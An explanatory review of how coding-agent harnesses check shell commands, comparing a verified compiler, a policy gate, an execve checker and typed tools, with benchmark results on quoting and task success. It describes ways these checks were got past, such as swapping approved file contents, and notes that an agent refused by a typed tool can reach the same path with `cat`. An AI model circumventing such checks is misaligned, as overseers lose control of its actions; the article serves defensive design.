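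The third review tested the version of ShellPlan in the published results against 21 working attacks of new kinds. None succeeded within the specifications, but the review found that a specially prepared folder could lead ShellPlan to write to Git's settings files. In 52 follow-up commands, this never led ShellPlan to run a program, but it led Bash to run one in 20.

The security faults became fewer and narrower, which is encouraging, but the second review found more errors in total than the first, even though the author already knew the code well. Most of the named security faults involve files and links rather than command parsing, so the file system seems to have been the hard part of building a safe executor. A database avoids most of this difficulty because its statements act on tables it controls.

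### A gate that judges realised actions

A different design checks a description of what a command would do. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, built such a system for Windows. An agent can submit a structured request containing an operation from a fixed list, full paths and typed arguments, so the gate that checks the request has no shell syntax to interpret. Each approval works once and applies only to the exact file bytes the gate examined.

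These details were added in response to failures. An early version compared only the request, so an attacker could get a file approved, replace its contents and have the replacement run. In the finished system, 7.7% of attacks succeeded, compared with 98.3% with no controls, and 11.1% of harmless tasks were refused. With the gate but without the operating system's sandbox, 30.8% of attacks would have succeeded.

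Coding agents mostly produce shell text, however, and the follow-up study, *What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026), handles such text on Linux. It puts a component called a realiser in front of the gate to turn each command into a "realised action", which records the program, its operands, where each path resolves and how many targets an expansion added. If the command gives the program by its path, the record also includes a fingerprint of the program's contents. Seven rules then determine whether the gate allows the action, refuses it or asks a person.

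The realiser classes pipelines, command substitutions and grouped commands as undecidable, so the gate doesn't allow them, even one as simple as `grep -rn TODO src | wc -l`. The realiser splits commands at semicolons and newlines but analyses each part separately, so it can't use a variable set in one part to interpret the next. Li's compiler handles far more of what agents write, because a plan can represent how commands are combined.

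Jing describes the gate as never parsing shell syntax, but the parsing has moved into the realiser, which partly relies on Bash. At one stage, the realiser returned an empty argument list for a command that Bash couldn't parse, and the gate allowed it because it found nothing to forbid. In the main experiment, Bash also ran each payload after the gate had judged its text, so the gate and Bash still interpreted it separately, without ShellPlan's central guarantee.

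The approvals are stricter than ShellPlan's in one respect. Each is tied to the identity and contents of the files involved as well as to the argument list, so replacing a file invalidates the approval.

The gate performed well in small-scale tests. It gave the intended answer on all 61 cases in a fixed table. When an executor enforced its decisions, the number of test scripts that caused forbidden effects fell from 25 to zero, and all eight harmless scripts still ran. Jing also planted 50 faults in the gate, and the test cases exposed 46 of them. The other four mostly point to missing test cases.

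OpenAI has published a third design as an experimental tool for Codex. It modifies Bash so that each attempt to start a program through `execve` first goes to a checker. Only Bash fully parses the command, and the checker receives the final argument lists, so pipelines and substitutions need no special treatment. However, the checker decides on one program at a time, so earlier parts of the command may already have run. Bash also opens redirection files itself, without calling `execve`, so the sandbox has to control those writes.

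### What nobody else has tested

Only the designers of ShellPlan and Jing's gate appear to have published tests of them. Each comes from a single-author preprint whose author wrote the rules and also wrote or chose most of the attacks. Jing acknowledges that the cases, rules and planted faults may share a blind spot, and that fixing the cases in advance is not independent validation.

Outsiders can't yet test ShellPlan. Li plans to release the code and full proofs after a 90-day period, ending in late February 2027, in which the agents' makers can fix the flaws. The most useful test would then be for outsiders to read the code and try to break it. Li's own reviews kept finding faults that fixed test suites had missed, and outsiders would probably find others.

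Somebody also needs to repeat the check of program options on other machines, because the effect-containment theorem holds only where the specifications are right. Li ran the check on one set of versions, including `grep` 3.11 and Git 2.43.0, and macOS ships different versions of several of these programs.

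## What does a coding agent lose when its commands must be structured?

A structured command reaches the harness as data with separate fields, such as a program's name and its arguments, so the agent can ask only for what the fields can express. A plain argument list can express only one program, but agents' commands usually involve more than one. Every structured interface has some limit of this kind, and ShellPlan refers a command to a person whenever the command uses syntax that its plans can't represent.

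### What agents use the shell for

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave two models only Bash for two sets of workplace tasks. Syntax such as pipes, redirections or command substitutions appeared in 94.3% of calls on the first set and 96.5% on the second. Loops and other control structures appeared in 27.5% and 67.8%, respectively. These figures overstate the need for a shell, because any call longer than one line counted and because most of the loops on the second set were inside longer programs that the agent had embedded in its command.

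An agent running Claude Sonnet also combined commands in *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026). It could make one Bash call per step and averaged 14.1 commands in 10.4 steps, mostly by using pipes.

Pipes and redirections are instructions to the shell, so they don't work in an argument list passed directly to a program. If a harness passed every word of `grep -rn TODO src | wc -l` to `execve` in a single list, `grep` would try to search files named `|` and `wc` and treat `-l` as one of its own options. Without shell loops, the model would have to issue a separate call for each repetition.

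Agents also rely on the working directory, the folder in which a program looks for files when it gets a relative path such as `src`. Each running program has its own, copied from the program that started it. The shell has to handle `cd` itself, because a separate `cd` program could change only its own directory and then exit. Some harnesses keep one shell open for a whole session, so a `cd` in one command still applies to the next. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) includes a tool description stating that state persists between calls. A harness that starts each program directly has to track the directory itself.

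The most common way for agents to change files is easier to replace. A heredoc is a redirection that feeds the lines after a command to it as input, and agents use it with `cat` to write whole files:

```
cat > notes.txt <<'EOF'
Ask O'Brien about refunds.
EOF
```

Heredocs that write files made up 29.2% of the 153,496 action commands counted in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026). A tool with two fields, one for the path and one for the contents, does the same job without a shell. Another 21.2% of the commands ran Python scripts. Structuring those commands helps much less, because the argument list doesn't show what the script will do.

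### One pipeline written as data

A structure can represent a pipe if its designer provides for one. In JSON, a text format for nested data, the TODO count might look like this:

```json
{
  "pipe": [
    {"program": "grep", "args": ["-rn", "TODO", "src"]},
    {"program": "wc", "args": ["-l"]}
  ]
}
```

Without line breaks and optional spaces, this takes 88 characters, while the shell command takes 25. The difference is smaller in practice, because a harness usually receives shell text inside a JSON field, and `{"command":"grep -rn TODO src | wc -l"}` takes 39. The model still writes more than twice as much, and a person who knows the shell will read the shell command faster.

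Awkward values change the comparison. Suppose the agent wants to find the text `$5 isn't "free"`. These are the two ways to write that one argument:

```
Shell:  '$5 isn'"'"'t "free"'
JSON:   "$5 isn't \"free\""
```

JSON needs escaping as well, but only for double quotes, backslashes and control characters such as line breaks. A person approving the command can also see where the argument starts and ends.

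Loops are much harder to write as data. This one prints the number of matching lines in each Python file:

```
for f in src/*.py; do echo "$f $(grep -c TODO "$f")"; done
```

A data format would need variables, file name patterns, nested commands and a loop to express the one-line command. The model would in effect write out by hand a parse tree that a parser could have built from that line. ShellPlan's approach of compiling shell text seems better for this reason, although its plans don't include loops either.

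### What ShellPlan turned away

Li also used the replayed sessions of other agents to measure how restrictive ShellPlan's limits are, by counting how many read-only steps it admitted. In sessions on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, ShellPlan admitted 343 of 456 read-only steps, or 75.2%. Codex's own checker allowed 73.0% of the same steps, so ShellPlan was no stricter on them than a product already in use.

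In sessions with OpenHands, an open-source agent, ShellPlan admitted none of 108 read-only steps. Every command began by changing to the project's folder, as in `cd /workspace/shop && grep -rn TODO src`, and ShellPlan doesn't support `cd`.

It also admitted 434 of the 1,523 NL2Bash commands (28.5%). That figure isn't comparable with the other two because Li counted every command in the sample, including ones that change files, which a read-only policy should block.

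Two changes could remove most of the losses on recorded sessions. Of the 221 read-only steps that ShellPlan referred to a person, 130 were referred because of `cd` and 68 because of `nl`, which prints a file with line numbers. Li suggests tracking the working directory in the compiler and writing a specification for `nl`. If nothing else blocked those 198 steps, the two changes would raise the admitted share from 61% to about 96%.

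The harness could also give agents less reason to use `cd`. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* describes a shell tool with a separate field for the working directory and tells the model to avoid `cd` unless absolutely necessary.

Admitting a step doesn't show whether an agent can finish its work, but the harmless tasks in Li's ten-model test do. Each model had ten, of which six were ordinary development tasks. The other four deliberately asked for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, such as `$?`, which holds the last command's exit status. The results differed sharply between the six frontier models and the four smaller ones:

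| Models and tasks | Completed with no gate | Completed with ShellPlan |
|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models, ordinary tasks | 36 of 36 | 36 of 36 |
| Six frontier models, unsupported syntax | 24 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Four smaller models, ordinary tasks | 17 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Four smaller models, unsupported syntax | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

The frontier models completed 56 of 60 tasks with ShellPlan, and the smaller models completed 18 of 40, down from 33 without it. Fifteen of the nineteen lost tasks asked for unsupported syntax. Supporting more of Bash could recover some of them, but it would make the compiler larger and harder to verify. Supporting more syntax wouldn't help with commands that run project code.

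The test did not include a developer at the keyboard, who would have rescued some of the tasks but would have been interrupted each time. Even without that help, agents finished the task in 36 of the 54 runs in which ShellPlan stopped a command, usually after rewriting the command.

### Options or JSON on the command line

People who write command-line tools face a smaller version of the same choice. Some advise them to replace a tool's ordinary options with a single `--json` option, on the theory that agents handle structured data well. Microsoft's *Don’t rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026) describes a test of this advice, published in July. It used an invented tool called `podctl`, which sets up a group of connected services. The task involved two services and more than thirty values. Heavily shortened, the two forms look like this:

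```
podctl create --service-name auth --service-port 8080 ...
podctl create --json '{"services": [{"name": "auth", "port": 8080, ...}]}'
```

Five models attempted the task five times in each form, using GitHub Copilot Chat on Windows:

| Model | Correct with options | Correct with JSON | Cost with options | Cost with JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.08 | $0.32 |
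| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.05 | $0.47 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | $0.05 | $0.54 |
| MAI-Code-1-Flash | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | $0.01 | $0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | $0.03 | $0.23 |

JSON never improved correctness, and it cost between 4 and 11 times as much. Microsoft attributes the extra cost to retries, many of them caused by quoting. In the three runs that Haiku failed, the agent wrote correct JSON but couldn't get it through PowerShell, the Windows shell it was using. When the testers repeated the comparison with Sonnet 4.6 on macOS, where the agent used Bash, JSON cost only 1.5 times as much.

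The JSON in this experiment was a quoted string inside a shell command, so the shell parsed it before `podctl` did. The result is a good reason to keep ordinary options in tools that agents call through a shell, but it is weak evidence about a harness that receives JSON directly and starts the program itself. Microsoft also argues that a fixed set of named options helps weaker models by giving them fewer ways to make mistakes. That is plausible, but the test used one invented tool and five runs per cell, so it can't separate this effect from the quoting problems.

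### Commands damaged by a second parse

*QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Li who wrote ShellPlan) measured quoting damage directly. Its 56 tasks cover 14 kinds of operation, such as writing exact text to a file or passing an argument unchanged. Each kind has one plain version and three with awkward characters. The model gets one attempt at a Bash command, and software checks the final state of the files, so any command that produces the right result passes.

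Eight model configurations passed between 78.6% and 100% of the tasks when their commands went straight to Bash. The researchers then reran the same commands, pasting each one unescaped between the quotation marks of `bash -c "..."`, and pass rates fell by between 55.4 and 73.2 percentage points. Commands for remote machines and containers often pass through an extra shell like this.

A simple search shows how the damage happens. Suppose the model writes `grep -rn "TODO later" src`, which is correct. After pasting, the outer shell receives this:

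```
bash -c "grep -rn "TODO later" src"
```

The model's first quotation mark closes the outer string, as the apostrophe in O'Brien did. The inner Bash gets `grep -rn TODO` as its script, and the rest becomes a parameter that the script never uses. `grep` then lists every TODO in the current folder without reporting an error. In a separate set of runs without the extra shell, 23.4% to 47.0% of failed commands still returned an exit status of zero, which normally means success.

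Correct escaping at the point of pasting removed the entire loss, and so did saving the reply as a temporary script and running that. Telling the model about the extra shell recovered between 30.4 and 60.7 points in six of the eight configurations and nothing in the other two. But the six that improved did much worse when the same commands ran without the extra shell, because the models had added quoting for it.

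Structured commands put values in separate fields that don't need shell quoting, but models did worse with them in a small pilot by Li and colleagues. Two models each attempted 18 tasks, and 25 of 36 attempts succeeded with structured operations, compared with 35 of 36 with raw Bash. The most common mistake was to copy the markers that the instructions had placed around a value into the value itself. Clearer instructions might prevent that, so the pilot is weak evidence against structure, though it doesn't show a benefit either.

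Pasting the same replies into a JSON field without escaping also lowered scores by 51.8 to 66.1 points, while encoding them with a standard JSON library didn't lower scores. QuoteBench therefore supports a narrower rule, that a harness should never paste a model's command into other code unescaped. A harness can follow that rule and still accept shell text.

### A few typed tools or a general shell

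A typed tool has named fields, such as a `read_file` tool with one field for a path. The main argument for typed tools is that they are easier to check, because the harness can compare the path with its rules without working out where the command begins and ends. The harness still has to consider what the path leads to. In its recommended prompt for Codex, OpenAI tells the model to "strictly avoid" the raw terminal when a dedicated tool exists.

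Typed tools may also make agents more consistent. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) ran 11,700 attempts at fixing software bugs with three models and six arrangements of tools. Overall success was similar in all six. But giving agents simple tools for searching, viewing and editing files in addition to Bash raised the estimated chance that nine attempts at the same bug would all succeed. The chance rose from 2.0% to 9.4% for the weakest model and by less for the other two.

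The agents in that arrangement still had Bash, so the result doesn't show what they would lose without it. In another arrangement, agents had only Python and did about as well with 41.6% fewer steps. Agents evidently don't need Bash, but replacing it with Python doesn't help a checker, since a Python program can do anything a shell script can.

The case for the shell is that models already know it well, and OpenAI makes this argument too in the same guide. It recommends a shell tool that takes the command as a string, and reports better performance with a string than with a list, though it gives no figures. It also says that Codex trained mainly with a terminal tool, so a tool that wraps a command works best when its name, arguments and output closely resemble the command's own.

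An argument list can still contain shell text, as it did in Codex's earlier interface. In September 2025, Codex's shell tool took an argument list, which the harness passed to `execvp`, a close relative of `execve`. But in its published prompt, OpenAI (2025) told the model to begin most commands with `bash` and `-lc`, so the list typically had three items, the last of which was a shell script. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) doesn't use a list. The shell is its model's only tool for working on the code, and the harness runs every command through `/bin/sh -c` so that pipes and redirections work.

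Mak and colleagues provide the closest comparison of agents with and without a shell. On tasks from a simulated software company, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.4% with only Bash and 44.9% with only typed tools. GPT-5.5 scored 67.1% and 45.3%. On analysis tasks from banking, consulting and law, the gap was only 4.8 to 7.4 points. Agents with only Bash used fewer tokens in every case, and adding typed tools produced no detectable gain. The researchers wrote the 60 typed tools for the software company themselves, so a better set might narrow the gap there.

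They also tested programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short Python program that can call approved tools but has no shell or other way to act. This restores loops and lets the program pass one tool's result to another, while the harness still controls every action. Opus 4.8 scored 52.9% this way on the software company's tasks, better than with single typed calls but far below its score with Bash. GPT-5.5 didn't improve.

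Mak and colleagues recommend Bash where an organisation can isolate whatever the agent runs, and programmatic tool calling where its rules require a fixed list of actions. This is reasonable advice for office work, but coding agents have less choice because they need to run the project's own code.

### The shell as a raw query

Harnesses that offer both typed tools and a shell make the same compromise as ORMs that accept raw SQL, because their designers can't anticipate every need.

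Raw SQL is the exception in a site built on an ORM, but in many harnesses the shell is the agent's main way to act. The safe defaults that reduced SQL injection worked because they covered most of what programmers wanted to do.

A raw query is also easier to supervise than a raw shell command. A programmer writes the query once, and a reviewer can find it by searching the source code. An agent chooses the shell while it is working, perhaps hundreds of times in a session, and can use it to do what a typed tool has just refused. If `read_file` rejects a path outside the project, the agent can try `cat` with the same path, so the restriction holds only if the check on the shell also blocks it.

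A harness could keep the shell but restrict its use, as Google did with conversions to trusted SQL strings. Typed tools would run immediately, while shell commands would need approval from a strict gate or a person. This would work only if agents readily used the typed tools, and there is some evidence that they would. OpenAI found that adding a Git tool, with an instruction to use it, completely stopped the model from running Git through the terminal.

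That Git tool, however, takes the whole Git command as a single string. The choice of tool identifies the program, but the harness still has to parse the rest. Separate fields for the subcommand, options and file names would be easier to check but, according to OpenAI, less familiar to the model.
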